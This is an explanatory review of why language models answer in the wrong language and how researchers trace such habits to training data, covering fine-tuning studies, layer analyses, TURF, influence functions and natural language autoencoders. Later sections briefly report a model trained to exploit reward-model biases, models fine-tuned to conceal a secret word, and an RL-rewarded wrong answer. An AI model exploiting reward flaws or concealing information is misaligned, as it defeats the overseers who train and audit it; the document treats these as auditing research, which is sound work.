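GPT-5-Chat inserted a Chinese or Japanese character in about one translation in 175, and Qwen3-235B in about one in 44. These rates can't be compared with the pass rates from 2024, because the task is different and a single character is enough for an error. The first column is stronger evidence of unprompted switching, because nothing in the prompt accounts for a Chinese character, while a Latin letter may come from a word in the English source that the model failed to translate.

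Companies have since replaced most of these models. In studies from 2026, the highest error rates come from prompts that mix two languages, where people can disagree about which language the model should answer in.

### The effect of English-only fine-tuning

Llama 3's problem with changing language unasked arose after pretraining. Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. They did this work at Cohere, which makes Command R and R+.

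| Model | Base, line-level pass rate | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

A base model continues text, and text that starts in Korean usually continues in Korean. Base models can have a high pass rate without giving good answers. Command R's base version, for example, often translated the prompt instead of answering it.

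English-only fine-tuning can undo this tendency because its examples fit both the rule "answer in the language of the prompt" and the rule "answer in English". The model therefore gets no penalty for learning the second rule instead of the first. A Korean prompt with a Korean response fits only the first rule, so even a small number of such examples should help a great deal.

Marchisio and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Command R's base model in several ways. Their multilingual SFT data was still 90% English, and most of the rest was machine-translated. For preference tuning, they used either English-only data or data that was half multilingual.

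| Training after the base model | Line-level pass rate, same language | Word-level pass rate, same language | Line-level pass rate, explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

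The first column supports the two-rule explanation. English data made the model more likely to switch out of the user's language, and a mix with 10% non-English data almost eliminated the problem. The last column shows a benefit of English data. The base model almost never followed a request such as "Reply in French", but after SFT on English data alone it followed most of them, presumably because the requests were in English.

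English-only data may not explain all of Llama's failure. Marchisio and colleagues consider it the likely cause, but in their experiment English SFT lowered the pass rate by only about 8 points. Llama 3 lost more than 80 points between its base and instruction-tuned versions, though on a harder set of languages. Meta may have fine-tuned for longer or on different kinds of examples.

### Why stray words can increase as whole-answer errors fall

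Errors in single words became more common after multilingual training. The word-level pass rate in the table fell from 98.7% to 95.5% after multilingual SFT, and to 93.4% after preference tuning. So a model can learn to answer in Korean but put more foreign words into its Korean than the base model did.

*OLA* gives similar evidence from Ai2's 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models. The prompts were Korean questions with some English words in them. Characters from an unrelated script, such as Russian or Japanese, appeared in 0.24% of the base model's responses, 1.88% after SFT and 7.77% after preference tuning. For Qwen 2.5, the rate rose from 0.24% in the base version to 2.00% in the instruction-tuned version. Longer answers may explain part of the increase.

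One of OLMo's errors was in an answer about Liberation Day, the Korean holiday that marks the end of Japanese rule. Instead of the word "colonialism", the model wrote its Russian equivalent in Cyrillic letters, except for one syllable in Korean script. The mixture still sounds like the Russian word. An error like this is hardly random, because the tokens have the right meaning and approximately the right sound but come from the wrong language.

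### Prompts and responses in different languages

Fine-tuning data can also directly teach a model to switch languages, by pairing prompts in one language with responses in another. In *CC-Tuning*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 20,000 prompts and responses in more than 60 languages, and compared several ways of adding to this data. One method, SDRRL, trains a model partly on its own answers in English and other well-resourced languages so that its abilities carry over to the rest. The resulting data often pairs a prompt in one language with a response in another, and models trained on it frequently switched out of the prompt's language.

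None of the other data had this effect to a significant degree, including a version with an English copy of every example. That version was more than half English, so the result fits Marchisio and colleagues' finding that a mostly English mixture is safe if it also contains other languages.

Another version added translation exercises, which also have different languages in the prompt and the response. These did no noticeable harm, probably because the prompt in a translation exercise asks for the change. The model can learn to switch when someone asks for a translation and otherwise stay in the user's language. SDRRL's mismatched pairs contain no such request. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that difference, since SDRRL also adds sentences that mix languages and partly translated text. A better test would translate a random share of the responses in ordinary pairs into another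 language and change nothing else.

### Which language does the model switch to?

The language a model switches to generally reflects its training data. When Llama 2 and 3 switch from the user's language, they mostly write in English. Qwen3-235B, from a Chinese company, inserted Chinese or Japanese characters more often than any other commercial model that Zhang and colleagues tested. But models don't always switch to the language with the most training text. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian.

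In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information. They invented 40 people and wrote seven questions and answers about each, in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They fine-tuned models on all 1,400 pairs until the models recalled them almost perfectly. Then they trained the models to make some of the answers less likely, but only in English.

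Qwen2 7B then gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Hwang and colleagues split each answer into fragments of three to six words and calculated the percentage in a language other than the question's. It was 100% for English, German and Russian questions, 95.7% for Korean and 0% for Chinese. Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining was mostly in English, averaged 0.27%. Qwen2 had kept much of its knowledge. A language model that compared content regardless of language judged 92% of Qwen2's answers about people it was supposed to remember correct.

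Hwang and colleagues hypothesise that the probability shifts to the closest available language. The training penalises an English answer but not its Chinese equivalent, so a model that represents the two similarly can satisfy the objective by switching. Llama 2 has no good alternative to English, so it has to change what it says in English. In support, they ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of languages, and it answered English questions in Spanish. By their measure of similarity, the closest language to English was Chinese in Qwen2 (0.90, with German next at 0.87) and Spanish in Llama 3.1 (0.94, with German at 0.93).

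The switching also depended on the fine-tuning data. It didn't occur when the invented facts had been in English only, or when the unlearning covered every language. But the proportions of the fine-tuning data can't explain why Qwen2 switched to Chinese, because all five languages had the same number of examples. The tendency toward Chinese must come from earlier training, where a large amount of Chinese text could have made Chinese both common and close to English.

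The escape hypothesis doesn't fit some of the results well. It explains why English questions led to Chinese answers, but the training had not penalised German or Russian. Hwang and colleagues also tried a version that kept rewarding correct English answers about the people to be remembered. Qwen2's answers to those questions still had no overlap with the English reference answers, though nearly all were correct in content. Only two models switched, and the differences in similarity were small, so it is hard to conclude more than that the language a model switches to depends on its earlier training.

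The amount of training text in a language is also a poor guide to how often a model will fail in it. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 4 billion parameters on the Language Confusion Benchmark, with four worked examples in each prompt. Language confusion was not strongly related to how much web text exists in a language, or to how similar the language of the examples was to the language of the answer. It was more common in languages with non-Latin scripts, but script alone doesn't predict where a model will fail. Llama 3's pass rate was 77% in Russian, but only 10% in Vietnamese and 18% in Turkish, which both use the Latin alphabet.

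### What happens at the first wrong token?

A confusion point is the position where the first token of an unintended language appears. Marchisio and colleagues studied these points in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts. Five of the answers contained English, with nine confusion points among 1,500 tokens. The software sampled each token from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 75%. This set averaged 3.56 tokens at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. Entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly, was 1.23 at confusion points and 0.36 elsewhere.

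In one answer, the English word "called" was the third most likely token, with a 22% chance of being selected. Sampling can pick such a word by chance, but only because the model gave it a substantial probability in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Away from the confusion points, the model was no more uncertain in answers containing English than in the others, so the problem seems to be confined to those points. Nine points from one model are too few to say how general this is.

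Zhang and colleagues found that at confusion points in Qwen3-8B's translations, the token from the wrong language ranked first 56.74% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would therefore not prevent most of these errors. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so a suitable alternative was almost always available. These percentages cover only the positions where confusion arose, which naturally include many where the wrong token was likely, so they don't show that Qwen3-8B generally ranks the wrong language first.

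A single token can decide the language of the rest of an answer. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3 8B. They located the confusion point in each faulty answer and replaced only that token with the one produced by another version of the model, which had been through multilingual instruction tuning. The line-level pass rates changed as follows:

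| | Llama 3 8B | With one token replaced | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 15 languages | 36.5 | 68.9 | 96.8 |
| Italian | 34.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Russian | 28.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 19.3 | 57.3 | 88.8 |
| Turkish | 33.0 | 50.0 | 95.8 |

Replacing one token closed just over half the gap between the two versions. One Italian word makes more Italian likely, just as a code marker can lead to a whole program. The remaining failures suggest that in languages such as Turkish, Llama 3 often returns to English even after starting in the right language.

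The average combines two kinds of error. If an answer is entirely in English, the confusion point is its first token, so the replacement changes how the answer begins. If the English starts halfway through, the replacement only has to keep the model in the language it was already using. Reporting the two separately would show whether a correct start is enough or whether the model needs repeated correction.

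In several cases, the multilingual version added HTML tags or formatting that reminded Nie and colleagues of its instruction-tuning data. They did not trace the tags to particular examples, but the data that fixed one imprint may also have introduced another.

### A failed transition in the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32. Each layer revises a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the model computes its token probabilities from the last layer's version. To see what the model would have written if it had stopped at an earlier layer, Nie and colleagues used a tool called TunedLens, which converts the numbers at any layer into a prediction of the next token.

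They looked at the ten most likely tokens at each layer for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers even when the final answer was in the right language. In correct answers, tokens in the user's language rose steeply in the last few layers and overtook English. Just before a confusion point, English stayed ahead in those layers too.

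Nie and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons responsible. They scored each of the 14,336 neurons in each layer's feed-forward network by how much its output raised the log probability of the token at the confusion point. The 300 highest-scoring neurons for each answer were concentrated in the last layers. Most of them scored much lower in the multilingual version, and switching off 100 of the neurons whose scores had dropped the most reduced the confusion. This last result strengthens the evidence, because late neurons act almost directly on the output and might score highly for any token.

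*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure in Qwen3-32B. In this 64-layer model, the user's language begins to overtake English only after layer 55. The model's internal representations of the same question in English and in French, Spanish, Arabic or Japanese are nearly identical up to that point, then start to diverge. Not every multilingual model has an English middle stage. In the older BLOOM 7.1B, English tokens have a low probability throughout, and the language of the prompt is already prominent in the early layers.

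These studies locate the failure in the network, but its cause still seems to lie in the training data. Multilingual instruction tuning made Llama 3's failures rare without changing the model's design. The layer results help explain why an answer in the wrong language can be otherwise correct. If a model works out the content first and the language later, an error in the last few layers can leave the content intact.

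### Do some languages have an advantage in the vocabulary?

Zhang and colleagues propose another mechanism, which concerns the final calculation of token scores. For each token in its vocabulary, a model stores a vector called an output embedding. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of this vector, eᵢ, with the vector h that represents the text so far:

logitᵢ = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos(h, eᵢ).

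The first factor, the length of h, is the same for every token at a given step. The cosine measures how well the token's direction matches that of h, and so how well the token fits the context. The remaining factor, the length (or norm) of the token's embedding, doesn't depend on the context. If two tokens have the same positive cosine, the one with the longer embedding gets a higher score.

Suppose ‖h‖ is 20, and a Korean token has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50. Its logit is 10. A Chinese token with the same meaning fits less well, with a cosine of 0.44, but has a norm of 1.25, so its logit is 11. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logit, so the Chinese token is about 2.7 times as likely as the Korean one. If both norms were 1.0, the Chinese token's logit would be 8.8, and the Korean token would be about 3.3 times as likely as the Chinese one.

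To test whether real models have such a bias, Zhang and colleagues took the 5% of tokens with the longest embeddings in each model and calculated what share of each script's tokens were in this group. If embedding length were unrelated to script, every share would be about 5%. The last column of the table gives the percentage of translations in the earlier translation test that contained a stray Chinese or Japanese character.

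| Model | Chinese and Japanese tokens | Latin tokens | Tokens in other scripts | Translations with stray Chinese or Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.74 | 4.61 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.52 | 5.50 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38 | 5.95 | 1.34 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 5.04 | 2.40 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 | not tested |

Tokens in other scripts, including Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, are rare among the longest embeddings in every model. At one confusion point in Qwen3-8B, dividing each logit by the token's norm removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. Of the four models tested, Qwen3-8B has the largest share of long Chinese and Japanese embeddings and the most stray characters, while Gemma 3 has the smallest share and the fewest stray characters.

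The rest of the comparison is less convincing. Llama 3.1 inserted Chinese or Japanese characters three times as often as Qwen3-30B, despite having a smaller share of long embeddings for them. GPT-OSS has no embeddings for these characters among its longest 5%, yet it inserted them in 0.38% of its answers to programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew. Qwen3-8B has the lowest share of long Latin embeddings in the table, but it put stray Latin letters into 12.1% of its translations, more than any of the other three models tested. The English source sentences may have influenced those translations more than embedding length did.

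Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that embedding norms explain only some of the errors. Norms can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, such as the English words in Command R's Chinese answers, because both languages have long embeddings. They also can't explain confusion between two languages that both have short embeddings.

### When the right language is unclear

People who mix two languages in one message rarely say which language they want the answer in. *OLA* examined 335 chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, and found that users had named the desired language in only 45 of them. One of its test questions is "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The grammar is English, so *OLA* treats English as the expected language for the answer.

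To check such expectations, *OLA* asked six people, three native speakers of each language, which language they would expect an answer in, and kept only prompts on which at least two agreed. For more than 92% of those prompts, the annotators said an answer in the other language would bother them enough to reject it or to specify the language next time. The table shows how often models answered in English when an English question contained some words from another language.

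| Model | With Korean words | With Chinese words | With Indonesian words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after preference tuning | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

When the question was instead in the other language with some English words, these models answered in the expected language at least 93% of the time. Their bias is therefore away from English, the opposite of Llama 3's. Unfamiliar characters can't be the only cause, because Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English. The Chinese and Indonesian results are less certain, since nobody surveyed speakers of those languages about what they would expect.

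The models could answer in English, and all of them did so almost every time when explicitly told which language to use. When *OLA* had models choose a language before answering, more than 92% of answers on average were in the chosen language, so most errors came from the choice. The choice appears to depend on simple cues. Models were more likely to answer in Korean if more of the prompt's characters were Korean, and if its last word was Korean. The language of the first word made no comparable difference.

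*OLA* suggests that the cause may be training data in which most mixed-language prompts have non-English answers. This is plausible, since people who put Korean nouns into their messages are mostly Korean speakers and probably receive Korean answers in the training data. A few Korean words would then be a cue for a Korean answer, much as formal vocabulary is a cue for code in Tülu 3. However, nobody has counted such examples in these models' training data. It is also debatable whether a Korean answer is always wrong, since the user can evidently read Korean.

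Tamo and colleagues found the opposite bias when the instructions and the question were in different languages. When both were in the same language, Qwen3-32B answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in that language 45.17% of the time. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, it answered in the question's language 8.35% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 51.77% to 60.50%.

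Tamo and colleagues count every English answer to these mixed prompts as an error, but *OLA*'s annotators might not. They expected answers in the language of the instructions for tasks such as explaining a text or answering questions about it, and in the language of the text only when the task was to edit or continue it. By that standard, many of Qwen3-32B's English answers were in a reasonable language. The 45.17% is harder to defend, because the non-English prompts in that test gave the model no reason to use English.

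## How is a stray output traced to the data that caused it?

Developers who have the training data can search it for the wording of a stray output, look for examples with similar responses, or estimate which examples affected the output most. These methods find examples that accompany a habit, but they don't show that those examples cause it. When developers don't know what to search for, examining what the model represents internally before the stray text begins can help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, and they later found faulty training examples consistent with what they had seen.

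### Searching for the words

Keyword search requires only the text of the training data and a word to look for. Murray and colleagues used it after finding, with their search tool SURF, that Tülu 3 refused many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. They searched the SFT data for "iPhone 13" and found several examples of refusals to give technical details about the phone. These examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13 instead. The phone came out in 2021, well before Llama 3.1's knowledge ends, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the refusals.

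The search worked because the name is rare and was itself the cue. A search for "I hope it is correct" would work just as well. Searching for code fences would be much less useful, because it would return a large part of every coding dataset and wouldn't show which feature of the prompts mattered.

Corpus matching automates the search. OLMoTrace, a tool for models with open training data, finds passages in a model's output that also occur in that data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a Chinese sentence about a woman who reads about technology and takes programming classes, which OLMoTrace matched to instruction-tuning data. If such a sentence appeared in an English answer, the match would suggest examining the instruction-tuning stage.

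A match shows only that the same words occur in the output and the matched text, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the matched texts as the "memorised origins" of the output. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, most of them irrelevant. A newly written program may have no long match, so matching is better suited to boilerplate and stock phrases than to stray code.

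### How TURF works

Murray and colleagues built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to search for descriptions instead of exact words. It requires the full set of training prompts and responses, which it prepares once:

1. A language model writes ten attributes of each prompt, like those SURF uses, and ten of each response. Examples are "uses formal vocabulary" and "provides code examples".
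2. An embedding model converts each attribute into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that attributes with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups. "Informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same group. The response attributes stay ungrouped.

Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 examples yield about 9.4 million prompt attributes, an average of 376 per cluster. Murray and colleagues also tried embedding whole prompts, but found it hard to separate a prompt's subject from its style.

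TURF then traces a faulty response as follows:

1. A first judge, also a language model, lists ten attributes of the response without seeing the rubric that defines the failure.
2. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
4. It looks up the prompts that accompanied those responses, and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs among them.
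5. It assigns each attribute of the failing prompt to the nearest cluster. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected cue.

The first judge isn't given the rubric because a judge that has it tends to produce attributes such as "didn't follow instructions", which only restate the failure. The search needs a description of what the response contains.

To trace Tülu 3's unrequested code, TURF used the response attribute "The response provides extensive code examples". Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 came from examples whose prompts were in the cluster for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", so formal wording became the suspected cue.

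### Why a count shows only a correlation

The 831 hits mean that about 83% of the retrieved code responses had formally worded prompts, not that 83% of formally worded prompts received code. Judging whether 831 is high also requires knowing how common formal prompts are in the whole mixture. If 20% of all prompts were formal, we would expect about 200 hits by chance, roughly a quarter of the actual count. If 80% were formal, 831 would be close to chance. Murray and colleagues report that the formal prompts were concentrated in coding datasets, which makes the 80% case unlikely, but TURF itself ranks clusters by their raw counts.

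A low count can be stronger evidence than a high one if the matching examples are rarer in the training data. For Tülu 3's claim that Ai2 made other companies' models, the cluster of questions about a model's creator had only 212 hits. The training data has 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, so a random sample of 1,000 examples would contain about 0.2 of them on average. If the cluster consists only of those prompts, 212 hits is about 900 times the number expected by chance.

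A high count can also reflect something obvious. For the long, code-filled explanation of mergesort, the cluster "The query mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits, "mentions Python" had 312 and "is in Korean" had 3. (The counts add up to more than 1,000 because each prompt has ten attributes.) Prompts about programming tend to receive code. This helps explain why the model wrote code despite being told not to, but it doesn't reveal a hidden flaw in the data.

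Even a corrected count can't separate features that occur together. If the formally worded coding prompts also have a typical length or layout, the model may be responding to that rather than to the wording. TURF can only suggest features that a language model has described, and it searches only the SFT data, although Murray and colleagues observed the failures after preference tuning and RL. They describe their tracing results as correlations and use retraining to test causes.

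### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a particular output. They require the model's parameters as well as its training data. The original aim was to predict what would happen if one example were missing, which would otherwise take a separate retraining for every example. The usual formula is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, and L is the model's loss, or prediction error, on each. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. Without H, the formula just compares the two gradients. The score is high if the parameter changes that make the training example more likely also make the output more likely.

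The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies the method to grammar, therefore interprets a score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, "rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it".

Habits of form are also hard to trace, because a model may learn them from thousands of examples together. Removing any one of the examples behind "I hope it is correct" would change almost nothing. Methods that score the influence of single examples therefore aren't a natural fit for such habits, though the scores might still be useful if developers added them up by dataset.

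Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples in pretraining data are relevant to the behaviour under study, which researchers had mostly assumed until then. They used small GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data minus every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction, such as a reflexive pronoun ("himself"). When only the first model handled the construction correctly, they knew which sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions found them. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. The results also varied with the phenomenon, model size and the method of approximating H.

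One weakness of influence functions may be an advantage here. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the first study to use them on large language models found that surface features drove the scores more than meaning did. This is a problem for someone tracing a fact, but perhaps not for someone tracing a code fence. The scores could still reflect the wrong surface feature, such as the travel vocabulary in a Python program about a holiday. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing two nearly identical texts:

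ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻).

In their tests, s⁺ is a correct sentence and s⁻ is the same sentence with an error. For a stray output, s⁺ could be a maths solution that ends with "I hope it is correct" and s⁻ the same solution without that phrase. The training examples with the largest differences should be those that make the phrase more likely, not those that merely resemble the maths problem. Neither grammar study tested this on stray code or text in the wrong language, so it remains a suggestion.

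### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from the model instead of the data. It requires access to the model's activations and enough computing power to train two more copies of the model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation at a single token and writes a short explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards explanations that make the reconstruction more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as

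FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 if it is always exactly right. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable. The verbalizer writes ordinary English because it is first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text.

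### Why did Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian?

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes one of the prompts that an early version answered in Russian, an English message from a distressed person who is drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and can't sleep. Other English prompts led to answers in Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

Signs of Russian appeared in the activations before the word "vodka", which seems an obvious cue. The message begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here". The explanation for the token "next" included the words "the text opens with Russian", and the one for "sitting" included "broken English, likely translated from Russian". The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and a feature for Russia became active at "next" too. The system card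 calls the tool that wrote the explanations an "activation oracle", while the May 2026 paper presents the same investigation as a use of NLAs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. "Vodka" was therefore not necessary for the switch to Russian, though the test doesn't show what was.

They also examined five transcripts, one for each language, and searched the explanations for language names. The language the model eventually used appeared persistently, long before the switch. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the mentions weren't just random.

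Because the model seemed so focused on the user's supposed native language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the SFT data into English but left the responses in the original language. In such examples, the only clue to the response's language is any trace of the original language left in the translated prompt. A model can reduce its loss by learning to detect those traces, and may then find them in messages that people wrote in English. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

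This is good evidence, because the hypothesis predicted an unusual error before anyone had found it. The hypothesis is also plausible because in experiments by Ye, Feng and colleagues, models trained on data with mismatched prompt and response languages often switched languages. But *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, goes further and refers to "training data that caused this". Neither the system card nor the paper reports how often the model switched, how many faulty examples there were, or what happened when a model was trained without them, and the system card doesn't mention the faulty data at all.

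The early signs of Russian are also less unusual than they may seem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to Qwen3-8B as it read English essays by people with nine different native languages. They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify the writer's native language from either the essay or a few of the NLA's explanations, and it was generally more accurate with the explanations. A model can therefore represent a writer's native language without being able to report it reliably, and probably without any tendency to answer in it. The early Opus 4.6 differed in that it acted on this information. Applying the same tool to a version that answered these prompts in English would show how much of the internal signal was abnormal.

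### Two other cases from Claude's training

The paper's appendix describes a second behaviour that NLAs helped to trace, in which the model had learned a specific answer rather than a form of text. While solving a geometry problem during training, Opus 4.6 kept calculating the correct answer, 24, but writing 48. Anthropic often saw this "answer thrashing" on problems where the answer used for scoring was wrong, and in this case RL had rewarded the model for 48. An NLA explanation for a token in the problem statement included the words "the standard answer is 48". Another method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected incorrect answers in the data before they used the NLA, so here it supported an existing hypothesis.

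A third case in the system card is closer to corpus imprinting. Researchers had published conversations from an experiment about a fictional company called Jones Foods, in which a model reasoned inside a tag named "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING". When a prompt contained this tag and asked about animal welfare, Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, although the prompt contained none. Anthropic believes this happened because the model was trained on many of the published conversations. A keyword search for such a distinctive name is almost enough to find the likely source.

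An early version of Opus 4.6 also mentioned these instructions, though it declined to follow them. In Anthropic's test, the final version no longer mentioned them, but explanations of its activations still included phrases such as "told to operate as a Jones Food Company assistant". The association may have survived without affecting the answer. However, Anthropic had made the verbalizer from an early version of Opus 4.6, so the verbalizer itself could have supplied the name.

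### How far can the explanations be trusted?

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the model's input. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than specific details, and when they recur at several tokens. The Russian finding meets both criteria, and the sparse autoencoder supports it. The remark about "broken English" is more specific and comes from a single token, so it deserves less weight.

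More training doesn't solve this problem. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased during standard training, and proposes a training objective that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing made the statements substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague.

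*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. The text could still describe the activation wrongly, much as a code name can identify a person without describing them. An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this. An NLA that started from implausible descriptions reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as an ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

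It is also unclear whether NLAs can identify cues. Finding a cue means predicting what would happen if the prompt were different. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and similar tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a method that saw only the transcript. The champagne test was therefore necessary, and similar edits to the rest of the message might have revealed the actual cue.

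Running an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is also impractical, because the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

### What can outsiders establish?

Outsiders can't use most of these methods without the training data. Some companies release their models' parameters, though, so outsiders can read the activations.

| Method | What it requires | What outsiders can establish without the training data |
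|---|---|---|
| Keyword search or corpus matching | Training text | That the wording occurs in some public source the developer may have used |
| TURF | Training prompts and responses | Which cues another, public mixture might teach |
| Influence functions | Training data and parameters | Nothing about the secret data |
| NLAs | Activations | What the model may represent before the stray text, and so what kind of data might be responsible |
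| Editing the prompt | Ability to send prompts | Whether a feature of the prompt affects the response, but not where the model learned it |

If a developer releases both the original and the fine-tuned version of a model, outsiders can also compare the two. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They applied NLAs to the difference between each model's activations and those of its original, and recovered the word in most cases. A habit learned from one dataset among many would probably be harder to find than a word that was the whole point of the training.

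Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, and the model had learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An automated investigator had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. According to Anthropic, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs but no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without NLAs.

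Investigators that could search all the data did worse than those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Those with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from fine-tuning or RL, and ran most of their searches on data from those stages.

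## Do reinforcement learning, larger models and reused outputs weaken or spread the habit?

None of the three reliably removes a habit that SFT has created. In Tülu 3, later training strengthens some habits and weakens others, and even the largest version keeps the ones that Murray and colleagues measured. RL can also create new habits. Developers who train a new model on an existing model's outputs can pass on its habits.

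### Tülu 3 after preference tuning and RL

Ai2 released the versions of Tülu 3 produced by SFT, preference tuning and a final RL stage that rewards answers a program can check. To compare them, Murray and colleagues measured how much a cue changes the rate of a behaviour. They added the cue to copies of ordinary prompts and subtracted the rate on the originals from the rate on the copies. For example, if 10% of answers to English questions are very short, and 70% of answers to the same questions in Malay are, the effect is 60 percentage points.

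They give results for three habits of the 8-billion-parameter version:

- It answers questions in Malay or Indonesian more briefly.
- When a prompt contains "Write a Python function", it leaves out the usual introductory sentence and starts with the code.
- It uses a particular type of solution for mathematics problems with a long, elaborate framing.

Some of these effects grew after SFT and others shrank, but none disappeared. Murray and colleagues couldn't find a rule that predicts the changes, though they suspect the preference data would explain some of them.

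The effect is the share of short answers in Malay minus the share in English, so it can shrink even if the habit doesn't weaken. If preference tuning raised the English share from 10% to 30% and the Malay share stayed at 70%, the effect would fall from 60 points to 40.

A reward for correct answers unsurprisingly leaves harmless habits in place. The sympy habit is harder to explain because it survived RL on mathematics even though it makes Tülu 3 less accurate. Perhaps few of the RL problems contained the LaTeX cue, or perhaps the model used sympy so consistently on problems with the cue that it produced few other solutions for the reward to favour.

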